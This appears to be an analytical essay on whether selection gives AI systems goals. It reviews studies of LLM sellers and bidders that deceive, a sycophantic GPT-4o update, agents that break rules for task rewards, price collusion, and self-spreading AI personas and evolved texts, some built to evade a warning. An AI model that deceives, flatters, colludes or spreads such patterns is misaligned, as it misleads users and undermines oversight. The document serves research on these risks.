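The theory is more exact about traders. In *The Market Organism* (2006), Blume and Easley analyse a market where traders bet each period on whether event A or event B will happen. Suppose A happens 70% of the time. Ana believes this, while Ben thinks the chance is 50%. They start with equal wealth, save the same share of it, and divide their bets according to their beliefs.

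The price of a claim that pays one unit if A happens is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it starts at 0.6. If A happens, Ana's share of the wealth rises from 50% to 50 × 0.7/0.6 = 58.3%. If B happens, it falls to 50 × 0.3/0.4 = 37.5%. On average, the logarithm of the ratio of her wealth to Ben's grows each period by

0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082

After 100 periods, Ana typically has about 3,700 times as much money as Ben, and the price is close to 0.7. The price became accurate because money moved from Ben to Ana, not because either trader learned anything. The market as a whole behaves as if it were learning, since their shares of wealth change exactly as the probabilities of two rival theories do under Bayes' rule.

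This result requires complete markets, in which traders can buy a claim on every possible outcome, and traders who are equally patient. Patience matters because a trader who saves more can make up for worse bets. Suppose Ana's discount factor (the weight she gives to the next period relative to this one) is 0.90 and Ben's is 0.99. Each trader's prospects depend on the logarithm of the discount factor minus a penalty for wrong beliefs. Ana has no penalty, so her figure is ln 0.90 ≈ −0.105. Ben's penalty is 0.082, so his figure is ln 0.99 − 0.082 ≈ −0.092. Because Ben's figure is higher, he eventually owns nearly everything and the price settles at the wrong value, 0.5.

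*If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that in incomplete markets, traders with correct beliefs may not survive, even if they are as patient as the other traders. For example, over-optimistic traders may push up the price of an asset so far that better-informed traders sensibly save less and then disappear from the market. So even when we know that a market selects, we can't assume that it selects for the quality we have in mind.

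### What varies and spreads in a market for AI

Selection among AI systems can happen between the companies that use them, between the agents those companies run, or between versions of a model at the company that makes it.

| | Companies in an industry | Agents that companies run | Versions of one provider's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Costs, products, ways of working | Prompts, tools, memory, choice of model | Training data, reward signals, weights |
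| How a success spreads | The company grows or others imitate it | Staff copy the prompt or give the agent more work | One version replaces another for all users |
| Typical time | Years | Hours or days | Weeks or months |
| Who sees the result | Owners, lenders, rivals | Staff, and agents with access to sales data | The provider's staff |

Selection can act only on differences. If every shop rents the same model, and that model tends to exaggerate, competition between the shops can't explain why they all exaggerate. The cause would lie with the model's provider. A prompt can also spread for reasons unrelated to its content. If a company grows because it has cheap warehouses, its sales prompt will reach more customers even if it is worse than its rivals' prompts.

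The agents themselves may also see the results. Those in the simulated arithmetic market couldn't, but Pilgrim and colleagues mention other work in which an optimiser guided two sellers into colluding on prices. An agent that can see what sells may be aiming at sales, like the self-revising bidders.

### Training on an audience's approval

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when an audience's choices train a language model. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted the models to stay faithful to the source material. In each task, a model wrote competing messages about each of 1,024 items, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini played these people from short character sketches, such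 as one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*.

The researchers then trained each model on the messages that most of the judges preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the judges' comments. Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for faults. The table gives the results for text feedback. A gain of 5 points means the trained model won 55% of comparisons.

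| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Faulty messages, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation: 0.9% to 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation: 2.3% to 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Numbers not in the source: 5.7% to 7.2%; populist language: 26.7% to 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Numbers not in the source: 5.1% to 6.4%; populist language: 23.0% to 25.0% |
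| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Numbers not in the source: 1.7% to 4.8%; encouraging harmful acts: 1.6% to 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Numbers not in the source: 7.8% to 5.5%; encouraging harmful acts: 1.0% to 1.4% |

El and Zou's headline figures are relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute changes. The 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media is Qwen's increase from 1.7% to 4.8%. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% rise is Llama's increase under text feedback, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,024 to about 27.

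Selection certainly took place, since the judges' choices decided which messages the models learned from. It is less clear that selection caused the faults. Qwen's misleading pitches increased by 40% although Qwen hardly won more often, while Llama's posts became more popular and contained fewer unsupported numbers. El and Zou compared the trained models with untrained ones and the two training methods with each other, but they did not train a copy on randomly picked messages, which would have shown how much of the change came from the training step itself.

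Only some of the results recurred when the experiment was repeated with a different audience, which GPT-4o mini simulated from details such as age and income. Misrepresentation and populist language rose again, by averages of 18% and 19%. Unsupported numbers in campaign statements did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful acts fell slightly.

Where selection did increase falsehood, it probably selected for attractive details, some of which were false, rather than for falsehood itself. For example, one trained model described a watch case as silicone, which the product description didn't mention. The judges saw only the pitches, so the claim would have appealed to them just as much if it had been true.

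El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches from the trained and untrained Llama to 38 people, who chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Their significance test overstates the strength of the evidence because it treats the choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them. The result still suggests that the training made the pitches more appealing to people, not only to GPT-4o mini.

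This was not yet a market with many sellers. In training, messages from one model competed with each other, no seller could go bankrupt, and no customer received the watch case. As El and Zou acknowledge, real users might punish invented claims. Suppose false details let a seller make 56 sales for every 44 that an equally good honest seller makes. Each sale earns 10 units, but a returned item costs the seller 15. If a share *r* of customers return items after false claims, and nobody returns the others, lying pays when

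56(10 − 25*r*) > 440

which means when *r* is below about 8.6%.

At a return rate of 5%, sellers earn 8.75 units per sale if they all lie and 10 if they are all honest. But a single seller who became honest would make 21% fewer sales and earn about 7.9 units for every 8.75 a rival earned. Selection would keep the false details even though they made every seller poorer. At a return rate of 10%, selection would remove them. El and Zou's experiment can't show which would happen in a particular market, because that depends on returns, reputation and law enforcement.

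### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trained, tested and withdrew the update.

OpenAI uses several reward signals in reinforcement learning. For this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably increased the shift toward flattery.

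OpenAI then compared versions on a small number of users, who seemed to like the new one. Its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users. By Sunday 27 April, staff could see something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

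Selection acted in training, in the decision to launch and in the decision to withdraw. In training, flattery probably had a selected-effect function, which was to win approval. If agreeable replies received more thumbs-up ratings and those ratings strengthened the habit, then winning approval helps explain the habit. But the model may already have tended to flatter, and the weaker main signal may have stopped suppressing that tendency. In that case, the new feedback would not have given flattery its function. OpenAI could test this by training two copies with the same weakened main signal, one with the real user ratings and one with the same ratings assigned to replies at random. If only the first copy flattered people, the ratings caused the flattery.

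The launch decision is weaker evidence because the update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and users may have preferred it for those reasons rather than for its flattery. To tell whether users preferred the flattery itself, OpenAI would need to compare their ratings of flattering and non-flattering replies to similar questions within the same version.

OpenAI wanted users to like the model, but there is good evidence that it didn't want flattery. Its published guidelines for model behaviour already discouraged flattery, and it withdrew the update within days. The account is OpenAI's own, and a company has reasons to describe a fault as an accident, but the guidelines and the withdrawal don't depend on its word. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, so the result was foreseeable, though not intended. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces an earlier statement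 in which the company attributed the problem to its focus on short-term feedback. Such feedback, for example a thumbs-up for one reply, doesn't show whether the advice helped a month later.

Flattery probably had a function that nobody designed, but these accounts give no good evidence that the model had approval as a goal. The different kinds of bad behaviour could all have come from one habit of agreeing with the user's mood. A better test would use people who say they give a thumbs-up only to harsh criticism. A model pursuing approval should become critical, while one with a habit of agreeing should keep praising their work. The test should also include the earlier version as a comparison, since a model may criticise just because someone has asked it to.

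### Finishing the task or keeping the rule

Users also reward agents for finishing a job, which sometimes requires breaking a rule. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how selection acts on agents that must choose between the job and the rule. It extends an earlier result that when copies of an agent succeed and fail together, the fastest-growing lineage takes each action with a frequency equal to the probability that the action succeeds.

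Suppose finishing the task is rewarded in 80% of generations and keeping the rule is rewarded in the other 20%. If all copies face the same outcome in each generation, the fastest-growing lineage keeps the rule 20% of the time.

If each copy has its own customer, selection instead favours breaking the rule every time, even though a fifth of customers would have rewarded keeping it. If all copies share the same outcome half the time, the best lineage finishes the task 88% of the time. So we need to know who imposes the penalty, because a customer who stops using one agent puts much less pressure on the lineage than a regulator who suspends every copy.

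A test environment that rewards only finished tasks also favours agents that never keep the rule. Brennan and colleagues point out that this is true whatever objectives the agents started with, because selection acts only on what they do. A high score in such an environment is therefore not evidence that an agent will behave well elsewhere, and it does not show that the agent values the task above the rule.

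The model includes two other ways for an agent to settle the conflict between the task and the rule. One gives fixed weights to the value of the task and the importance of the rule. In one simulated environment, the best-fitting weights were 2.18 for the task and 2.98 for the rule. At a rule importance of 2.5, the agent broke the rule more often than not once the task's value exceeded 2.98 × 2.5/2.18 ≈ 3.4, even though people never rewarded this. The other way is to count what people have rewarded in each kind of situation and ignore the task's value. An investigator can tell the two apart by raising the task's value while keeping the rule the same. An agent with fixed weights will break the rule more often, but one that counts past rewards won't if it treats the situations as alike.

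Good conduct that an agent has learned by counting can wear off. Suppose people have rewarded the rule 100 times in some situation, and the agent then enters an environment that rewards only the task. With no initial leaning either way, its probability of breaking the rule after *n* more rewards is

(1 + *n*)/(102 + *n*)

The probability of breaking the rule reaches one half after 100 of these rewards. But if someone checks one decision after each reward, they will more likely than not have seen a violation after only 12. An agent that forgets older experience changes faster. If each new reward moves the probability of the rewarded action a tenth of the way to 1, that probability reaches one half within seven rewards, however long people had rewarded following the rule.

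Brennan and colleagues found a similar difference in small neural networks. Networks that learned to predict which action would be rewarded, and kept training on their whole history, broke the rule 12% of the time after 21 task-only rewards per situation. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time after three or four such rewards. The researchers have not tested this on language models.

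The model assumes that agents can't influence the people or programs that judge them, so it can't explain deception. It also takes what people reward as given. In the GPT-4o case, people probably rewarded agreement, and an agent that learned faithfully from their ratings would have learned to agree.

### The records that would support a stronger claim

Commercial success alone is evidence only that something about a product or its company helped it survive. It rarely shows which feature mattered, and almost never shows that an agent has a goal. Sometimes an as-if goal describes the market better than it describes any agent in it. Ana and Ben's market, for example, moved towards the correct price although neither of them was trying to correct it.

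To support more, a company would have to publish different records for different claims.

| Claim | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Selection spread the trait | The versions tried, including rejected ones, what each came from, how common the trait was in each, and a comparison trained without the relevant feedback |
| The trait has a particular function | Ratings or sales with and without the trait, while other features stay the same |
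| Nobody intended it | The criteria as written before the tests, who read the results, and the reasons for each decision |
| The agent pursues a goal | Tests of one fixed version in situations where the suspected goal and the best rival habit call for different actions, and the same tests on an earlier version |

OpenAI's account partly satisfies the third row. It identifies the new reward signal and explains the launch decision, but it gives no weights for the signals, no number of test users and no rate of flattery before or after the update. For agents that must follow rules, Brennan and colleagues recommend reporting how much experience of rewarded good conduct an agent has had, whether it breaks rules more often when the task is worth more, and how much task-only training it takes to produce the first violation. Companies also need to keep the model weights of withdrawn versions, because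 nobody can run new tests for goals on a deleted model.

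## Judging automated prompt search and agents that revise themselves

A program that searches for better prompts, or an agent that rewrites itself, can save every version together with its parent and its score. With these records, it is often easier to tell whether there was selection than it is in a commercial market. But it is often harder to tell who intended the result, because the new versions come from a language model, which may understand what they are for. If it does, we may have to count the model as the designer of something that no person planned.

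### How three of these systems work

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, kept a population of 50 units. A typical unit has two task-prompts, which a model uses in turn to answer a question, and a mutation-prompt, which tells the model how to rewrite the task-prompts. The search repeats these steps, typically for 20 to 30 generations:

1. It picks two units and scores each on a random batch of 100 training questions.
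2. It deletes the unit with the lower score.
3. It puts a copy of the winner in the empty place, after changing the copy with one of nine rewriting operations.

The simplest operation gives the model the mutation-prompt followed by a task-prompt. Other operations change the mutation-prompt itself, for example by asking the model to summarise and improve it.

In an automated search for prompts to solve school maths problems, the best prompt without worked examples was the single word "SOLUTION". It scored 83.9%, while a rival method's "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" scored 80.2%. The researchers wanted correct answers and had no interest in that particular word, so the search produced a means nobody had designed to a goal they had chosen. Chance also affects which prompt is selected. If one prompt is right 84% of the time and another 80%, and each is tested on a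 separate set of 100 questions, the worse prompt wins nearly a quarter of the comparisons.

A mutation-prompt spreads when the task-prompts in its unit outscore those in a competing unit. It may have produced those task-prompts, or it may only happen to share a unit with them. Fernando and colleagues recorded how often each mutation-prompt turned a task-prompt into a better one, which is the evidence needed to distinguish these cases.

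Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, gave the rewriter much more information. Their program works as follows:

1. It chooses a parent from the candidates that score best on at least one validation task, favouring those that lead on many.
2. It runs the parent on a few training tasks and records the model's reasoning, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
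3. A language model reads this record and rewrites one of the parent's prompts.
4. The program runs the new version on the same tasks and discards it unless the score improves.
5. It scores each surviving version on the full validation set and adds it to the pool with a note of its parent.

Over six benchmarks, this raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 53.0% to 65.2%.

The third system, from *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), rewrites whole coding agents without changing the underlying model's weights. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change will help. The 2025 system replaces the proof with a test. It starts with an archive containing one agent. In each of 80 iterations, a parent agent from the archive reads the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and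 edits a copy of its code to add it. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores badly.

An agent that solves a share *α* of the test tasks and has *n* working children becomes a parent with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(*α* − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + *n*)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. An agent that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to be chosen. The second factor keeps the search from concentrating on the descendants of a few successful agents.

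The agents couldn't change this rule. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* lists later systems, such as Hyperagents, that make the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure of whole clades (an ancestor and its descendants).

### Is the rewriter an intender?

A language model that rewrites prompts could be an intender if it knows what the prompts are for. Claude was not an intender in the token market, because its instruction did not mention money or tokens.

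Promptbreeder's rewriter gets more information. The task-prompt can show that the subject is maths, and some operations include a description of the problem. But the rewriter is seldom told which prompts did well. In early trials, Fernando and colleagues found that the model didn't understand the scores and just copied prompts from the list. One operation lists the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that the best come first. The model tends to imitate whatever comes last, so it imitates the best prompts because of where the researchers placed them, rather than because of their quality.

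GEPA's rewriter is a much better candidate for an intender, because it receives scores and feedback, along with an instruction to "infer detailed task description about the task I wish to solve". But a rewriter can have information about an aim without using it. To test this, an investigator could give it the same prompts and records three times: with the correct scores and feedback, with good and bad results swapped, and with no scores or feedback. If its rewrites improve performance in the first case and harm it in the second, the rewriter is using the results. If the rewrites are much the same in all three cases, they come from its own habits.

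Such a rewriter carries out the engineer's overall aim, but it may also have intentions of its own. If I hire a builder to finish a house by June, he may decide to leave out the insulation. I intended the deadline, he intended to omit the insulation, and perhaps neither of us intended the damp that follows. For an AI system, we likewise have to ask separately who, if anyone, intended its aim, its means and its side effects.

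"Nobody designed it" can therefore mean either that no person did or that no person or AI system did. If a rewriter chose deception as a way to win contracts, an AI system intended the deception even if no person did. The deception is then not teleonomic, because it came from an intention. People's intentions will matter most to someone deciding whether a company meant to deceive its customers, but someone asking whether selection alone can create a purpose also has to rule out intention in the rewriter.

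The wording of a prompt may not show what it was selected to do or how it does it. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA with the reward reversed, to find prompts that made GPT-5 Mini worse at competition maths without contradicting the task. The winning prompt added remarks about honey and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy fell from 76% to 10%. Most responses ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer. The researchers intended to lower accuracy, but they learned how the prompt did so only by reading the responses.

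### What selection adds to an informed rewriter

Suppose a blind rewriter produces ten variants of a prompt. Two raise the score by 6 points and eight lower it by 5. The average change is −2.8 points, but a program that keeps only the improvements gains 6. An informed rewriter might produce ten variants that gain 5 points on average, with nothing discarded. The final prompts would score about the same, but the gain comes from selection in the first case and from the rewriter in the second. An investigator needs the scores of the rejected variants as well as the accepted ones to tell the two cases apart.

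Zhang and colleagues ran comparisons that nearly separate the two. One version had no archive and always modified the latest agent that could still edit code, whatever its score. Another kept the archive but had the original agent do all the rewriting. The table shows the share of tasks solved on two coding benchmarks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
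| Latest working agent is always the parent | 23% | 14% |
| Original agent does all the rewriting | 39% | 28% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |

An agent that read its own failures and tried to fix them made almost no progress unless the system could also return to better versions in an archive. This is good evidence that choosing among versions mattered, even with a well-informed rewriter. But the archive also let the search explore several lines at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preferring high scores. Agrawal and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing which version to rewrite, but every variant of their program kept the rule that a rewrite must improve the score, so their comparison can't show how well the rewriter would do without selection.

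The archive's entry rule favours agents that can still edit code, whatever else they do. An agent could have this ability without having the goal of keeping it. Zhang and colleagues wanted agents to have the ability, and the agents' changes were mostly practical, such as replacing a single line instead of a whole file. A test could offer an agent a change that would raise its benchmark score but remove its editing tool. An agent that cared only about the score would accept, and its lineage would end because it could no longer edit code. If agents from late in the search refused more often than the starting agent, even when told that the archive no longer mattered, that would suggest they had developed a goal of keeping the ability.

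People also chose the benchmarks. If a benchmark leaves out something that matters, such as security, a more efficient search may only reach the wrong result sooner, as Lo and Zhao proved for their model.

### Two sellers with one prompt

*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) tested whether revising a prompt for profit leads to collusion. Two GPT-5.2 agents each sold one product in a simulated market for 30 periods. They saw each other's prices but could not communicate. Both used the same prompt, which initially contained no strategic advice beyond the standard instructions. A language model revised the prompt three times, each time after reading the records of four markets. Tian told it to write general advice without specific prices and barred it from using the prompt for secret messages.

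The sellers' prices were already above the competitive level before any revision. Three rounds later, their total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit was closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.03). Both can be true at once. Suppose a monopolist would earn 20 units on each product, and the sellers at first earn 22 and 10. Their profits differ from the monopoly figure by 2 and 10, an average of 6. If they later earn 16 each, the average difference falls to 4, but the total is still 32. So the result may mean that the sellers divided their profit more evenly, at no greater cost to customers. The evidence is also modest, because if Tian compared all three later rounds with the start on both measures, and the six tests were independent, chance would produce at least one result this strong about 17% of the time.

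Collusion was not selected for, because there was no selection among prompts. The model revised the prompt 24 times as it worked through the records of two sellers in four markets, and each revision replaced the last whether or not profit had risen. There were no rival prompts to spread at different rates, and no population in Garson's sense. The advice may still have a function derived from the revision step, which was meant to raise profit.

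That purpose was explicit. The standard instructions told each seller to maximise its user's profit, and Tian describes the reviser's task as maximising aggregate profit. Profit summed over both sellers is what a monopolist would maximise. It is less clear whether the reviser intended collusion as a means. Its second version advises a seller to raise its price when competitors do, which would help both keep prices high. But its third recommends staying clearly below the market leader, and prices would fall if both sellers tried that.

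Real selection between sellers might have worked against collusion. Suppose two sellers earn 10 units each at a high price and 6 each at a low one, and a seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 14 and leaves the rival with 4. If both sellers always share a prompt, the high-price prompt earns more. If sellers with different prompts meet at random, the low-price prompt earns more against either kind of rival, so it spreads. A prompt that does well when both sellers use it may therefore not survive competition with other prompts, although a prompt that punished undercutting in later periods could change this.

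### Bidders that lied before they revised

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, claim that self-revision under competition makes deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy". They set up 50 scenarios in which two agents bid for a contract. In their example, the client has $5,000 and needs a website in 14 days. One bidder is within budget but needs 21 days, while the other can meet the deadline but charges $6,500. GPT-4o played the client, who knew only what the bidders said. It also acted as an auditor, comparing the bidders' statements with the facts.

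After a session, a bidder learned whether it had won, read the client's feedback and rewrote its strategy. The table shows the results when the instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| Model | Win rate, before and after | Deceptive turns, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6% to 48% | 64% to 78% |
| Qwen3-Max | 8% to 44% | 52% to 68% |
| Grok-4 | 10% to 40% | 36% to 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% to 36% | 54% to 70% |
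| Kimi K2 | 2% to 32% | 44% to 56% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4% to 20% | 40% to 60% |

At least 84% of each model's sessions already contained a falsehood before the agents revised themselves, so they did not learn to lie through revision. The bidders were prompted to persuade the client to choose them, and the client was instructed to check, among other things, whether a bidder had explicitly promised to meet the requirements. In the website example, neither bidder could truthfully promise that.

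More frequent lying also seems unlikely to have caused the extra wins. When Ying and colleagues allowed GPT-5 to deceive, 78% of its turns were deceptive before any revision, and it won 8% of contracts. The revised agent in the table had the same share of deceptive turns but won 48%. It may have told more useful lies or presented its offer better. Of the six, DeepSeek had the largest rise in its share of deceptive turns and the smallest rise in its win rate.

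The low starting win rates are puzzling. With one proposal per bidder and no mention of deception, the first bidder won about 6% of contests on average and the second about 2%. The client's instructions were to name one of them the winner, so the two rates should add up to 100%. Until someone explains the missing wins, the size of the increase is hard to interpret.

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, any rare alternative does worse. Testing whether deception is stable requires a population of deceivers, a few honest bidders, and enough rounds to see which kind spreads. Ying and colleagues revised one bidder once and had no competing population, so their experiment tests neither stability nor selection.

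One of their other conditions counts somewhat against the claim. They told some agents to win without lying, and Gemini then won every contest against a rival that was allowed to lie. But about 40% of Gemini's turns were still deceptive, so the condition can't show how well an honest bidder would do. Gemini also made over five false claims per session, compared with about 3.7 for agents that revised without such guidance. Ying and colleagues interpret this as a sign that honesty needs more intense rhetoric, but they measure intensity by counting false claims.

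There is better evidence that the agents themselves intended the deception. In a smaller set of ten scenarios, where the instructions allowed lying, Gemini explicitly chose deception in its reflections in 80% of turns, and Qwen did so in 60%. When asked, these agents also recognised their deceptive statements as deceptive. An agent's account of its reasons may be incomplete, but here it fits what the agent did. The researchers gave the agents the goal of winning, and the agents appear to have chosen lying as a means to it.

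An agent that aims to win should stop lying when lying would make it lose. To test whether an agent has this aim, the client could check deadlines and prices before deciding, and tell the bidders that it will. An agent that kept making the same false promises would be following a habit rather than trying to win.

### Drift without copies

An agent can also change without rewriting anything. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025, revised February 2026), Han, Xiong and colleagues added each decision and its reward to the agent's context, the text it reads before it acts. In one test, agents could answer maths problems directly, which deducted 0.2 units from their reward, or use a coding tool, which deducted 0.7. A correct answer earned 1.2 units on an easy problem and 5 on a hard one. Using the tool therefore increased the expected reward only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more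 than 10 percentage points on a hard problem, or more than 42 on an easy one.

The agents worked through up to five easy problems before facing hard ones. One version of Qwen3-4B, which the researchers had trained to use the tool, used it on 57% of hard problems when no easy ones came first and on 17% after five easy ones. Its accuracy on them fell from 59% to 45%. Han and colleagues describe such drift as a move towards self-interested strategies that earn more. But by using the tool less, this agent saved only about 0.2 units per hard problem and lost about 0.7 in rewards. The other three models tested also earned less on hard problems after five easy ones. An agent pursuing reward would have gone back to the tool when the problems got harder, so this looks like a habit carried over from the easy ones. Some of the decline may come from the longer context, which the researchers could check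 by adding unrelated text of the same length.

Nothing in this test competed or left copies, so the change was learning within one agent. A second test looks more like selection. In each of three rounds, eight agents decided whether to collude, then saw everyone's choices and the results. Colluders' money grew by 20% if enough agents colluded and shrank by 20% if too few did. Agents that stayed out kept what they had.

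When collusion needed only two or four agents to succeed, it rose from round to round, even in models that the researchers had trained against it. In one run with a threshold of four, the number of colluders went from five to seven to all eight. When collusion needed six or eight agents, it fell, often almost to zero. Agents with a goal would respond to the payoffs this way, but so would agents that simply copied whatever had just succeeded. To distinguish the two, researchers could let collusion succeed at a threshold of four and then tell the agents that colluders will now always lose. Agents pursuing money would stop colluding at once, while imitators would continue for at least another round.

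### The six systems and the five judgements

| System | Was there selection? | What was selected for? | Who intended the result? | Would the regime favour a goal over a habit? | Is the behaviour directed at a goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promptbreeder | Yes, through contests between prompts | Correct answers | The researchers wanted accuracy but did not plan the wording | Little reason to think so, with one kind of task per search | Untested |
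| GEPA | Yes, but the informed rewriter may do much of the work | Benchmark scores | The researchers chose the aim, and the rewriter probably chose some of the means | Possibly, if the tasks vary enough | Untested |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes, and progress nearly stopped without the archive | Benchmark scores and the ability to edit code | The researchers wanted both, and the agents chose the features | Possibly, since coding tasks vary | Untested beyond the assigned tasks |
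| Tian's sellers | No, since each revision replaced the last | Nothing | Tian specified profit; it is unclear whether the reviser intended collusion | No selection regime to judge | The instructions supplied the goal of profit; collusion as a goal is untested |
| Ying and colleagues' bidders | No, since one agent revised itself once | Nothing | The researchers specified winning, and the agents appear to have chosen deception | No selection regime to judge | Untested when lying loses |
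| Han and colleagues' agents | No for tool use; arguably for collusion, if agents copied successful choices | Profitable choices, if there was selection | Nobody wanted less tool use on hard problems; the agents may have intended to collude | Copying the last success was enough in the collusion test | Tool use looks like a habit; collusion followed the payoffs, which fits a goal or imitation |

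## Deciding which thing has the goal: AI personas that spread between users

Researchers controlled the systems in the last section, so it was usually clear which agent or prompt to test. Personas that spread among the public are harder to judge, because their spread involves a chatbot, its user and a piece of text. The researcher Adele Lopez described the best-known case in *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025).

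### What Lopez found

In about April 2025, ChatGPT users, mostly using GPT-4o, began to report that their AI had "awakened" during long chats. The personas claimed a kind of self-awareness and wrote at length about spirals and recursion, so Lopez calls them spiral personas. Many users then posted on a persona's behalf. Some shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chat. Others made "spores", collections of information about one persona that let it continue in a new chat or in another company's model. Several aims recurred: awakening more personas, keeping memories between chats, winning rights for AI, and getting spiral writings into the training data of later models.

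CivAI's *Parasitic AI* (2026), a follow-up by Lopez, says that about 30% of cases led to a project such as a forum or a manifesto. According to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026), she estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025.

Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts, mostly on Reddit. A search like this can show that such personas exist, but it is a poor way to learn how common or how uniform they are. For example, she treats certain alchemical symbols as a sign of these personas, so one without the usual symbols and vocabulary was easier to miss. The search also leaves out people who never post about their chats, which probably makes the 30% too high for users in general. She had few transcripts, and a post rarely shows who first mentioned spirals or whether the user had already read someone else's seed.

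Users complained that others had stolen insights from their chats, so she believes that the main themes mostly arose independently. But those users may have forgotten where they first read a phrase. If she is right, though, thousands of chats produced the themes separately, and selection did not spread them.

### The persona as a symptom

Lopez considers the persona to be the agent and the model to be more like the material it runs on, partly because users can move a persona from GPT-4o to another model. In *Persona Parasitology* (2026), Douglas instead focuses on what is being copied, which he says is the underlying pattern of information. This pattern can exist in both models and people. On this view, the persona is more like a symptom, just as a cough is a symptom of a virus and can spread it even if the patient doesn't want to infect anyone.

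Douglas concludes that a persona's intentions can differ from whatever makes the underlying pattern spread. A persona might sincerely want peaceful coexistence while its pattern spreads aggressively and harms users. A persona that seems to suffer might spread especially well because people try to help it. Likewise, a pattern's rapid spread is not evidence that any persona wants to spread it. Lopez and Douglas can therefore both be right, since what acts need not be what gets copied.

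Douglas takes his predictions from the study of parasites. A parasite that depends on one host for a long time does better if it harms the host only a little, while one that has already left its offspring elsewhere can afford to do more damage. He compares long private relationships with the first kind, and manifestos written for future training data with the second. He predicts that:

1. within about a year, distinct strains will appear that suit different routes, such as Reddit posts or private relationships;
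2. features that help the pattern spread, such as seeking continuity and advocating AI rights, will last, while spirals and alchemical symbols will be less stable;
3. if companies suppress the personas, subtler ones will appear within months;
4. very mild and very harmful cases will both become more common, with fewer in between.

Douglas proposed checking for distinct strains in late 2026, and said that if the phenomenon still looked uniform then, that would be evidence against strong selection. So far nothing has confirmed the prediction. In August 2026, TechRepublic was still describing the same themes. It also reported that spiral posts fell sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February, although about half of the accounts Lopez first recorded were still active. But news reports are not counts of variants, and Douglas had warned that strains would take longer to appear if the phenomenon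 stayed small.

A laboratory study, *Mind Viruses*, gives some evidence on the second and third predictions. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) evolved texts that spread from one AI agent to another. A carrier agent, which had the text in its standing instructions, exchanged messages with a fresh agent. The program then erased the conversation but kept the agents' files. If the fresh agent's files held instructions likely to make it pass the content on, it became a carrier in the next session.

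In one chain, a text about AI welfare lost its position on AI rights but kept the idea of a "chain of minds", the kind of continuity Douglas would expect to last. The researchers also tried to evolve texts that could spread among agents given a brief warning about self-spreading ideas. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one new agent. The best of them used much subtler language and reached one agent about 5% of the time. Texts that could overcome the warning were therefore hard to evolve, at least in a short search against one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

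The study does support Douglas's basic claim that selection can act on a text. In chains of 20 sessions, some altered versions spread better than the originals. One successful change added a growing list of the agents that had passed the text on.

### Five possible bearers

Anyone who says that "it" is trying to spread in the spiral case has to say which thing they mean, because there are at least five candidates.

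| Candidate | What gets copied | What varies | What lasts | Could it behave flexibly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text (a seed or spore) | The wording | Phrasing, length, instructions | Versions that people save or repost | No, it does nothing until a model reads it |
| Persona | Its character and aims, often loosely | Name, tone, aims | Personas that users return to or rebuild | Yes, within a chat |
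| Model | The weights | Training and updates | Versions the company keeps running | Yes, but differently in different roles |
| User with AI | Habits of posting and pasting | The user's beliefs, who writes the posts | Pairs that keep going | Yes, but the user may do the planning |
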